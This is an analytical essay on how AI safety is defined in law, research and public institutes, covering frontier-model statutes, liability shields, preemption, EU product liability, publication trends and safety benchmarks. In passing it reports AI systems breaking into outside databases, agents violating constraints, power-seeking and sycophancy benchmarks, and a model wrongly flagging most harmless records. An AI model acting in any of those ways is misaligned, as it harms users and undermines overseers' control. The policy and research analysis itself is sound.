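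### Penalties under the frontier laws

SB 53's own penalties are small. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, or for making a prohibited false statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue to collect the fine. According to the California State Assembly, amendments reduced the maximum from $10 million. They also exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

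Both large and smaller frontier developers must report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty section provides fines only for large developers.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) reports that Illinois allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and that again only the attorney general can enforce the law. New York settled on the same amounts after its legislature had passed a version with maximums of $10 million and $30 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU AI Act's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

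Suppose the company has promised an extra week of outside testing before each release, and that a week's delay would cost it $20 million. A single $1 million fine wouldn't by itself make the test worth doing, even if the company were certain to be caught skipping it. But the statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the attorney general might find several, and the company would also have to consider its reputation.

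A developer's breach of its own safety framework could matter more in a lawsuit by victims of a catastrophe than in an enforcement action by the attorney general. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their frameworks, so a breach also violates a safety statute, and a mass attack with a biological weapon is the kind of harm the statute addresses. Victims of such an attack could argue that the violation establishes negligence. The company would reply that it wrote the standard itself, and that courts usually treat a firm's internal rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, not as the legal standard. Nobody has yet tested the victims' argument under SB 53.

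Someone might also try to enforce SB 53 through California's unfair competition law, which the four non-profits are using. That law covers unlawful business practices, and courts have let private plaintiffs base claims on statutes that give them no right to sue, unless the legislature has ruled this out. SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek fines, but it doesn't mention private suits for an injunction against a developer that breaks its framework. A plaintiff would still need to have lost money or property, and a court could decide that the legislature intended only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

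### The incentive to promise less

Because California can fine a company under SB 53 for breaking its own framework, a cautious lawyer will advise the company to promise less. A developer that promises eight weeks of outside testing and carries out six has violated the law, while one that promises only to consider outside testing and does none has not, even though its model is less well tested.

A developer can also avoid breaking a promise by weakening it first. It must publish a justification for the change, but the justification doesn't need anyone's approval. Although the framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds and cybersecurity, the developer doesn't have to meet a minimum standard on any of them.

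There is little direct evidence that companies have responded in this way. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons, and the timing alone doesn't show that the law influenced the decision. Companies can also limit their exposure by keeping a separate document for regulators, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

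This separation may not work. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. SB 53 also prohibits false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in.

Tort law creates the opposite incentive. A jury can find that reasonable care required outside testing even if the company never promised it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, for example, a court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, though carrying them was not standard practice. Cutting a promise therefore reduces the risk of a fine but not the duty of care, and the published change may be useful evidence for a plaintiff.

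### Laws that make compliance sufficient

Legislators can change the ordinary rule that compliance isn't enough to avoid liability. The mildest change is a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that a compliant company took reasonable care until someone proves otherwise. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as first passed, used one for discrimination by high-risk systems. A safe harbour goes further and protects any company that meets set conditions. If it fully covers a kind of claim, meeting those conditions is legally sufficient to defeat that claim.

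The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), bill SB 3444, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and had followed the protocol before release. The bill defined critical harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through certain weapons or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

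The conditions were easy to meet. The bill set no standard for how good the protocol had to be. The protocol had to describe how the developer would monitor a deployed model, but immunity depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer that then neglected the monitoring might have kept its immunity, unless a court considered the neglect reckless. The bill also waived both documents for a model that the developer did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

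The shield would have protected developers only when the harm was very large. If courts awarded $5 million for each death, a careless developer might owe $495 million after an accident that killed 99 people and nothing after one that killed 100. The parents of the depressed man could still have sued, but the families of 100 people killed in a model's attack would have had to prove recklessness or intent.

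SB 3444's liability shield might also have covered the chemical plant explosion. Unlike SB 53, the bill included crimes of recklessness and negligence. If a human operator would have committed such a crime by making the same mistake as the model, the victims would have lost their claim against the developer.

Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anthropic backed another bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually require proof of the defendant's state of mind. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible".

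There is a case for some limit on liability. A company can pay no more than it owns, so the threat of a $500 billion judgment may not deter it much more than bankruptcy would, and insurers may refuse to cover a loss that large. American nuclear law deals with a similar problem by capping the industry's liability, but it also requires plant operators to contribute to a large pool of money for victims. SB 3444 offered victims nothing in exchange for giving up their claims, so it is hard to justify on these grounds.

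SB 3444 never left committee. Its official record, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), lists repeated deadline extensions and then a return to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May 2026. Illinois instead passed SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed. According to *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later said that the company's blanket support for SB 3444 had been an oversight and that it had never supported the liability shield. His account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's earlier statements, since the shield was the bill's main provision and a company spokesperson had defended the bill's approach in April.

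### Federal preemption

Congress could do something similar for the whole country through preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. It has come close to restricting state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept laws his administration considered onerous.

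An executive order alone can't displace a state statute. That takes a federal statute, a regulation authorised by one, or a conflict with the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, but Congress had apparently passed no such law by the beginning of December 2026. The proposals included the Great American AI Act and a bill that Anthropic was promoting. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's bill would let the government block a model only over a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

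The effect of a federal law about catastrophe alone would depend on how much state law it displaced and whether it preserved tort claims:

| State rules displaced | With a clause preserving tort claims | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Only those on catastrophic risk | The depressed man's parents and the victims of a catastrophe can both sue | The parents can sue, but the victims of a catastrophe may not be able to |
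| All those on the safety of frontier models | Both can sue, but laws such as SB 243 may disappear | Neither may be able to sue |

In the bottom right cell, avoiding catastrophe would nearly be legally sufficient for safety. Federal law would require nothing about suicide, and states could not add their own requirements through their statutes or courts.

Congress could produce this result without mentioning lawsuits. Federal law bars states from imposing their own safety "requirements" on certain medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the word includes duties under tort law, so a patient injured by a federally approved catheter could not sue over its design. If Congress barred state "requirements" for frontier models, developers would make the same argument, particularly if an auditor had passed the model under federal rules.

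A company can still be liable when a statute doesn't say whether it blocks lawsuits. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the US Supreme Court let a musician keep her award after she lost an arm because of an injected drug, even though regulators had approved the drug's label. Congress had not expressly barred lawsuits over drugs, and the maker could have strengthened its warning without breaking federal law.

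A clause that preserves tort claims protects victims better than silence, but it does not guarantee that their claims will survive. The federal car safety law contained such a clause, yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court rejected a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints. If a federal AI agency deliberately let developers choose their own safeguards, a developer could argue that a jury must not hold it liable for its choice. To rule out that argument, Congress would have to state that federal standards are minimums and that complying with them is no defence.

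### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, while American judges are still working out whether it is one. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and caused their harm, but not that the developer was careless. Compensable harm includes death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, with no minimum number of victims.

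A chatbot case could still run into a problem like the one in *Garcia*. The directive's preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer might argue that a chatbot's harmful reply is information. The injured user would answer that the reply shows how the software behaves. That seems the better argument, because nobody wrote the reply before the software generated it.

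Compliance has much the same status as in American tort law. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must presume a defect if the product fails a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that the person suffered. Meeting every requirement is no defence unless a requirement itself caused the defect. The AI Act's stated aims include protecting public health and fundamental rights, so a European family could more easily connect a suicide to a breach of the Act than a Californian family could to a breach of SB 53. The European family would still have to show that the duty breached was a product safety requirement, and the code of practice isn't one because it is voluntary.

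Courts can also order a developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. This could help families who can't examine a model's training or its internal tests. But the directive applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. OpenAI released Astra in September, so the older rules would apply unless OpenAI later modified it substantially.

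The directive is also narrower than the AI Act because it does not provide compensation for discrimination or privacy violations alone. An applicant rejected by the biased hiring model would have a claim under the directive only if the experience caused, for example, a diagnosable psychological injury. Otherwise, she would have to rely on discrimination law.

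## How the definitions affect research and public institutes

A definition of catastrophe influences which tests people pay for before a model has done harm, while lawsuits and fines mostly come afterward. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biology, so the company needed biology tests for Astra. California requires large developers to send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. Firms that sell hacking tests therefore have customers with a legal reason to buy, while firms that sell tests for unfair lending have to rely on a developer's conscience or its fear of a discrimination suit.

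Silva and Oduro (2026) argue in *Whose Safety?* that the tests companies want influence which research can get funded and published. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge each other's work, especially once journals and funders have adopted those boundaries. Both accounts are plausible, but companies also build tests for reasons other than their definitions. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests in 2025, although its definition of severe harm didn't require it.

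### The renamed institutes

A minister can change what a public institute studies. In a speech on 14 February 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the institute's concerns, and says that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". eWeek contrasted this with the institute's aim at its launch in November 2023 to explore all the risks of AI, including social harms.

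Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. If they were right, the government mainly changed the institute's stated definition to match the one it already used in practice.

The new remit covers fraud and child abuse images as well as catastrophes. These crimes usually harm people in many separate incidents, and California's frontier law would cover almost none of them. The British government limited the remit to crime and national security, which leaves out a hiring model that ranks applicants unfairly without anyone intending it. That limit has an exception, since the government said in a statement ten days later, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

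The institute's later work has been broader still. It and Oxford University produced the 2026 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An institute that studied only catastrophes would have had little reason to run them. They fit Kyle's remit because he promised protection from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". The institute also tested Astra's ability to hack, which any of the definitions would cover.

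The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a different concern in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). The group saw the British institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of frontier models, and warned that weaknesses in those models could threaten national security.

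On 3 June 2025, four months after the British institute changed its name, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In 2025, a sceptic could have used the word "demonstrable" to exclude loss of control from this testing, but that would be harder after the Hugging Face breach.

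CAISI also has duties that have little to do with catastrophe. It looks for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' AI systems, acts as the industry's main contact in government, and opposes "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It can also study a social harm when the model is foreign, since its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek covered both their security and how often they repeated the Chinese government's misleading political claims.

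In an advocacy group's response, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. That may be true of the testing, but an institute that also promotes the industry's interests has a reason to avoid unwelcome findings about American models. This incentive would matter more if Congress passed the Great American AI Act, because CAISI would then license the auditors who assess the largest developers.

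### What researchers study

Most published papers on AI safety are about risks other than catastrophe. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) narrowed 2,783 search results to 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which can make a model misclassify its inputs. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour and included the few papers on malevolent superintelligence.

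Their method partly explains this result. They searched for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" also matches many ordinary engineering papers. They left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Their search ended on 1 November 2023, less than two months after Anthropic published the first frontier framework, so the review can't show how the frameworks affected research.

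Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They took a narrow definition of safety from the companies' frameworks and counted ordinary robustness separately. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers.

Even under this definition, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about catastrophe, which covers the control of untrustworthy models, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Another 72% of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. The count of 28 probably understates the work on catastrophe, because companies often publish tests of dangerous capabilities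 in their own reports, such as the Astra system card.

Mentions of everyday harms were rare in the safety papers too. About 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, and only eight safety papers mentioned race. Part of this gap comes from the definition, since Silva and Oduro normally counted work on social bias in language models as ethics. They therefore also checked the wording of all 254 papers they had identified as focusing on race, and found that only three described the racial harm in safety terms.

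Safety's share of papers rose most steeply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%, just after the first frameworks. But the rise also followed the release of ChatGPT, which drew many researchers to language models, and a count of papers can't separate the two causes.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five AI companies and six American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. They searched the papers for words related to high-risk uses and effects, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Papers containing these words made up 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found six company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural risks such as sycophancy. None covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with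 them.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk, but they did not test either explanation. The small gap between companies and universities is some evidence against the commercial explanation, because universities have no chatbot products to protect. Strauss and colleagues argue that the philosophy also spread to universities, through research centres at Berkeley and Stanford.

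Access to data may explain more, because developers can see what people say to their chatbots and outside researchers mostly can't. The current lawsuits also give developers a reason to keep those records private. OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, for example, came from data that no university had. The companies' choice of topics also influences other researchers. Company papers in the sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

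### Collaboration between safety and ethics researchers

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped who writes papers with whom. They used keywords to label 6,442 papers from 12 conferences as safety, ethics or mixed, and labelled the authors in the same way. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. Chains of co-authors connected 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the researchers shuffled the labels at random.

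The separation is real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Of these authors, 51% had the mixed label, though one paper of each kind was enough to earn it. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics researchers. With shuffled labels the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide.

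A map of co-authors can't show why researchers work apart. Researchers tend to collaborate with colleagues who share their methods and departments, and safety and ethics researchers differed in both before any company published a framework. None of these four studies tracks grants, so they provide no direct evidence of how the definitions affect funding.

### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

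Some critics claim that focusing on future catastrophes draws attention away from harms that are already happening. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Depending on the experiment, everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were or how much they would matter.

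The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause such harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points.

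The second experiment provides the best evidence for the critics. People who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons. The larger third experiment found no such drop.

These results are evidence against the idea that reading about long-term risks simply distracts people from present harms. But the experiments measured opinions after participants read a few headlines, not budgets or laws. Participants could rate every harm as serious, whereas an institute that assigns a tester to biological weapons can't also assign her to unfair lending. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

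Evidence from papers and laws is mixed. Silva and Oduro counted 318 ethics papers in 2020 and 1,213 in 2025, but safety research grew faster. Ethics research might have grown more if safety had attracted fewer people, but nobody can tell from the totals. California passed its frontier law and its companion chatbot law in the same session, which suggests that legislators can deal with both kinds of harm. In Europe, by contrast, the code of practice made discrimination optional but kept four other risks compulsory. The British institute dropped bias to focus on crime and national security, so talk of extinction was probably not the main reason for the change.

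### Methods that serve both aims

Competition for money matters less when the same research reduces both kinds of harm. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give the example of robustness, a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or hostile. A robust model is harder to trick into helping with a weapon and less likely to misread an unusual medical scan. Roytburg and Miller draw a parallel between interpretability, which safety researchers use to look for deception, and the transparency that ethics researchers want for people affected by automated decisions.

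A developer can also use similar software to monitor for requests about pathogens and for signs that a user is suicidal. But for each, it has to collect examples, decide how many false alarms to tolerate and employ someone to respond. If its definition of safety covers only pathogens, it may never do this work for suicidal users, even though it has the technology.

A safety measure can also cause harm. Silva and Oduro cite studies in which filters for toxic language and some forms of alignment training disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A team that checked only whether its filter blocked dangerous content would not notice this.

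### Tests that mostly measure general ability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) argues that many safety tests don't measure safety separately from general ability. The researchers used 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of 26 chat models a general capability score, then checked how closely the models' ranking on safety tests matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety test.

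| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising very capable models | 78% |
| Discrim-Eval | Unequal treatment by age, gender and race | 33% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
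| Sycophancy | Resisting the answer a user wants | −67% |

A company could train a larger model, score higher on the first three tests and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They would use the name "AI safety" only for research goals that are separable from general progress in AI. That definition would not follow the usual division between catastrophe and everyday harm, because it would include most of the bias tests they examined and exclude some popular measures of alignment.

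A test can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off. The score is then reasonable evidence about the model but poor evidence that the company's safety research achieved anything.

Later studies of AI agents found more mixed results. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers on long tasks, more capable models generally behaved more safely. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared models from nine product families with their successors in the same 40 scenarios. Five successors did better than the older model and four did worse, so a newer version is not necessarily safer.

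In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work. Models' R-Judge scores had a 71% correlation with their scores on a standard knowledge test when the researchers gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 16% when they counted only the safe ones. Under R-Judge's official scoring, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

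The tests also ranked the same models very differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It scored worst at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, wrongly flagging 96% of them. AgentHarm's main score doesn't distinguish a model that refuses a harmful task from one that tries and fails, so Llama may have looked safe partly because it failed at the tasks.

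Even a sound test may not measure what the definitions require. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 81% covered only known risks that the designers had specified in advance. Companies and American states define catastrophe by the severity of harm, but only 36 of the tests distinguished between levels of severity, and only 14 of those came with a principled reason for the levels used.

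Most of the tests are also poorly suited to measuring diffuse harm, which depends on how often people ask for something as well as how often a model complies. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the two rates. In their example, Anthropic's older Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hateful or toxic content. But users made hateful or toxic requests nearly three times as often, so the model would comply with about 69 of them in every million queries, compared with about 11 requests about self-harm. Yu and colleagues took their usage rates from a public collection of chatbot conversations, but the developer of a current model usually has far better usage data than anyone else.

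## The case for and against defining safety by catastrophe alone

People who write AI rules that cover only catastrophe usually think other harms matter too. In the September 2025 interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, listed discrimination, job losses, deepfakes and scams among the risks of AI, and said his bill was "never intended to cover the field". He and others have given several good reasons for treating catastrophe separately, but it is harder to find a good reason for calling a model safe just because it will not cause a catastrophe.

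### Harm that nobody can undo

The Frontier Model Forum considers frontier frameworks most useful for risks that a model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause very large harm, that have a credible path to occurring, and that could be instantaneous or irreversible. Such risks usually give little warning, so a developer may have no time to react. Nobody can recall a contagious virus the way a bank can reconsider a loan. A court can order the developer to compensate the victims, but their claims could bankrupt it and still leave most of their losses uncovered.

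Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers needn't wait for harm before they act. They point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode. They are unsure whether warnings about the most extreme risks from AI are right, but think the consequences of inaction would be extremely serious if those warnings are right.

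This is a strong argument for dealing with catastrophic risks before release instead of afterwards. But it also applies to some smaller harms, because a suicide is irreversible too. Catastrophes differ in scale and in the possibility that humanity would never recover. Someone might conclude that preventing them should always come first, however much good a company could do by preventing smaller harms.

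Avoiding catastrophe would not be sufficient for safety even if it took absolute priority over preventing other harms. Those harms would still matter when comparing models that are equally unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If only one of two such models leaks medical records, for example, the other is safer.

### Scarce attention

Regulators can investigate only a limited number of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that an incident reporting system start with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have sometimes made the important reports hard to find. They cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents would cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits probably far exceed the cost.

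Suppose a state office can investigate 200 reports a year. A narrow rule brings in 100 reports, 20 of them serious, and the office investigates them all. A wide rule brings in 10,000 reports, 50 of them serious. If the office picks 200 at random, it will find only one serious case on average.

A sensible office would screen reports quickly before choosing which to investigate, rather than pick at random. If screening discards 95% of the trivial reports and keeps 90% of the serious ones, about 540 remain. The office can investigate only some of these and will find about 17 serious cases, slightly fewer than under the narrow rule. If screening discards 99% of the trivial reports, the office can investigate everything that remains and will find 45. The wider rule is therefore better only if the office screens well, which supports starting with a narrow rule and widening it later. Bommasani and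 colleagues recommend reviewing the criteria periodically for this reason.

Deciding what to investigate first is also different from deciding what is safe. Emergency departments treat heart attacks before broken wrists, but doctors don't tell a patient with a broken wrist that she is well. Limited resources are a weaker excuse for large developers, since OpenAI, for example, already tests its models for many everyday harms.

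### What people can measure

Companies can comply with a rule more easily if they know in advance what it covers, and regulators can enforce it more easily if they can check the facts themselves. It is easier to agree on whether an incident caused fifty casualties than on whether it involved "unfair treatment." Bommasani and colleagues warn that a law may fail if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them, and they cite New York City's experience with a law requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to publish bias audits. Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18, and an outsider couldn't tell whether the others were breaking the law or weren't covered by it.

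But before releasing a model, a developer can't count deaths and has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that most such estimates are qualitative, and that the numerical ones often come from experts because there is no historical data. By contrast, a tester can measure bias in a hiring model fairly directly by giving it thousands of pairs of applications identical except for the names. If safety were defined by the harms that are easiest to measure, the definition would favour many everyday harms.

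Like the Assembly committee that analysed SB 53, Bommasani and colleagues considered bias and privacy violations better established than AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, for which the evidence was unclear but growing. That evidence has since grown considerably. Singer and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that once-hypothetical risks had become documented concerns, because models had found unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases. This strengthens the case for strict rules about catastrophe without weakening the evidence for bias and privacy violations.

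Bommasani and colleagues still want policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond older technology such as search engines. That is a sensible way to decide whether a new AI law is necessary, but it is less useful for deciding whether a product is safe, because a new car with bad brakes is dangerous even if older cars had bad brakes too.

### What a legislature will pass

Wiener compared his two bills on the podcast *Scaling Laws* in October 2025 (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). SB 1047 would have made developers liable if they neglected safety testing and something bad happened. "That didn't fly," he said, so he wrote a transparency law instead, SB 53. His office presented it in a California State Senate press release as putting the companies' voluntary commitments into law. Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law* describes how his office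 also amended the bill to match the California report more closely. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the result "much narrower than its predecessor". An earlier version of SB 53 had passed the state senate by 37 votes to none.

Legislators seem to care at least as much about what a bill requires as about which harms it covers. SB 1047, a law about catastrophe, passed the legislature and had nearly 80% support in polls, according to Wiener, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 covered roughly the same subject with much lighter duties, and it succeeded. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in San Francisco Public Press, reports critics' view that these compromises left loopholes. California's companion chatbot law, which has no casualty threshold, passed in the same session, which contradicts the common argument that only a law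 about catastrophe can pass.

Wiener's experience supports writing separate bills, because each additional harm brings additional opponents. But votes in the California legislature can't establish what makes a system safe. Wiener himself said on the podcast that the public was also worried about discrimination, jobs and chatbots that encourage children to kill themselves.

### Laws that already cover other harms

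A defender of the narrow definition can point out that discrimination, fraud and negligence were illegal before chatbots existed. Bommasani and colleagues agree that regulators don't necessarily need new powers to deal with harm from AI, and suggest that agencies review their existing powers for gaps. Their report leaves out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres and many kinds of misuse, which they describe as subjects for other work.

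This is the best argument for keeping SB 53 narrow, but it doesn't support treating catastrophic risk as the whole of safety, because someone who relies on discrimination law to deal with a biased model already accepts that the bias is a problem. The argument also depends on the other laws being adequate. They mostly apply after someone has been hurt, a federal law could displace some of them, and they can leave gaps, as with the chemical plant explosion.

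### The argument for covering all harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend their wide conception of AI safety, which covers all harm, by conceptual engineering. This means asking what a concept is for and then choosing the version that serves those purposes best. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's typical research projects belong together. It should also help to reduce the harm that AI causes.
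2. Much of the field's central work, such as interpretability and making models robust, involves experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. The aim of reducing harm is what unites this work with research on future dangers.
3. Serious and everyday harms often have the same causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.
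4. A field limited to catastrophe would automatically give less priority to some research that reduces harm, and would leave out some experts who know how to reduce it.
5. A field that judged every project by how much harm it would prevent would not make these mistakes, so it would probably prevent more harm.

They add, about step 4, that a catastrophic definition in practice requires a researcher who studies today's models to argue that the results will apply to future, more dangerous ones. Two papers could report nearly the same experiment, and only the one whose authors already thought in terms of catastrophe would count as safety research.

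The fifth step is the weakest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a narrow field with a wide one whose members choose projects purely on merit. That assumption almost guarantees that the wide field does at least as well, because a restriction never helps people who would have chosen perfectly without it. Real researchers follow fashions, prefer problems they can publish quickly and disagree about merit. A narrow field might do better if it protected unfashionable work on rare disasters. Whether it would is an empirical question that Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't settle by comparing imagined communities.

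They also reject the view that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates how likely they are and reduces the risk. If this view means only that both fields try to prevent harm, it adds nothing to their definition. If it means that AI safety must use engineering methods, it excludes too much. For example, philosophers who study whether an intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power aren't doing engineering, and neither are people who design licensing rules for large models.

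Harding and Kirk-Giannini's objection is convincing as a point about the field, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model has a different problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that many technical parts of AI safety are examples of safety engineering, so engineers may have a good way of deciding when a system is acceptable even if they can't define the whole field.

### Dilution, priority and political disagreement

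One worry about a wide definition is that "safety" will come to mean everything good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that their definition excludes, for example, questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and ways for AI to improve human life. If a government used a harmless system without authorisation, the objection would be about legitimacy, not safety. This reply shows that the definition has limits, but it doesn't resolve the practical worry about dilution, because a company with 50 safety tests can hide a bad result on one behind good results on the other 49.

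Another worry about the wide definition is that catastrophe would lose its priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm. They suspect it would not, but give little evidence for this. For a reader who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in 1,000, the risk amounts to an expected eight million deaths. That reader could accept the wide definition and still spend most of the money on preventing catastrophe. The experiments on news headlines also found little sign of crowding out, at least in people's opinions.

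Disagreement about what counts as harm is a more serious problem. The Frontier Model Forum notes that governments generally recognise the risks in frontier frameworks, while cultural factors may shape how people see other risks of AI. Nearly everybody opposes an epidemic, but people disagree much more about whether a chatbot's answer on immigration is misinformation. A regulator that could block a model for such answers would have a dangerous amount of power over speech. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in a footnote that safety research mostly takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure it.

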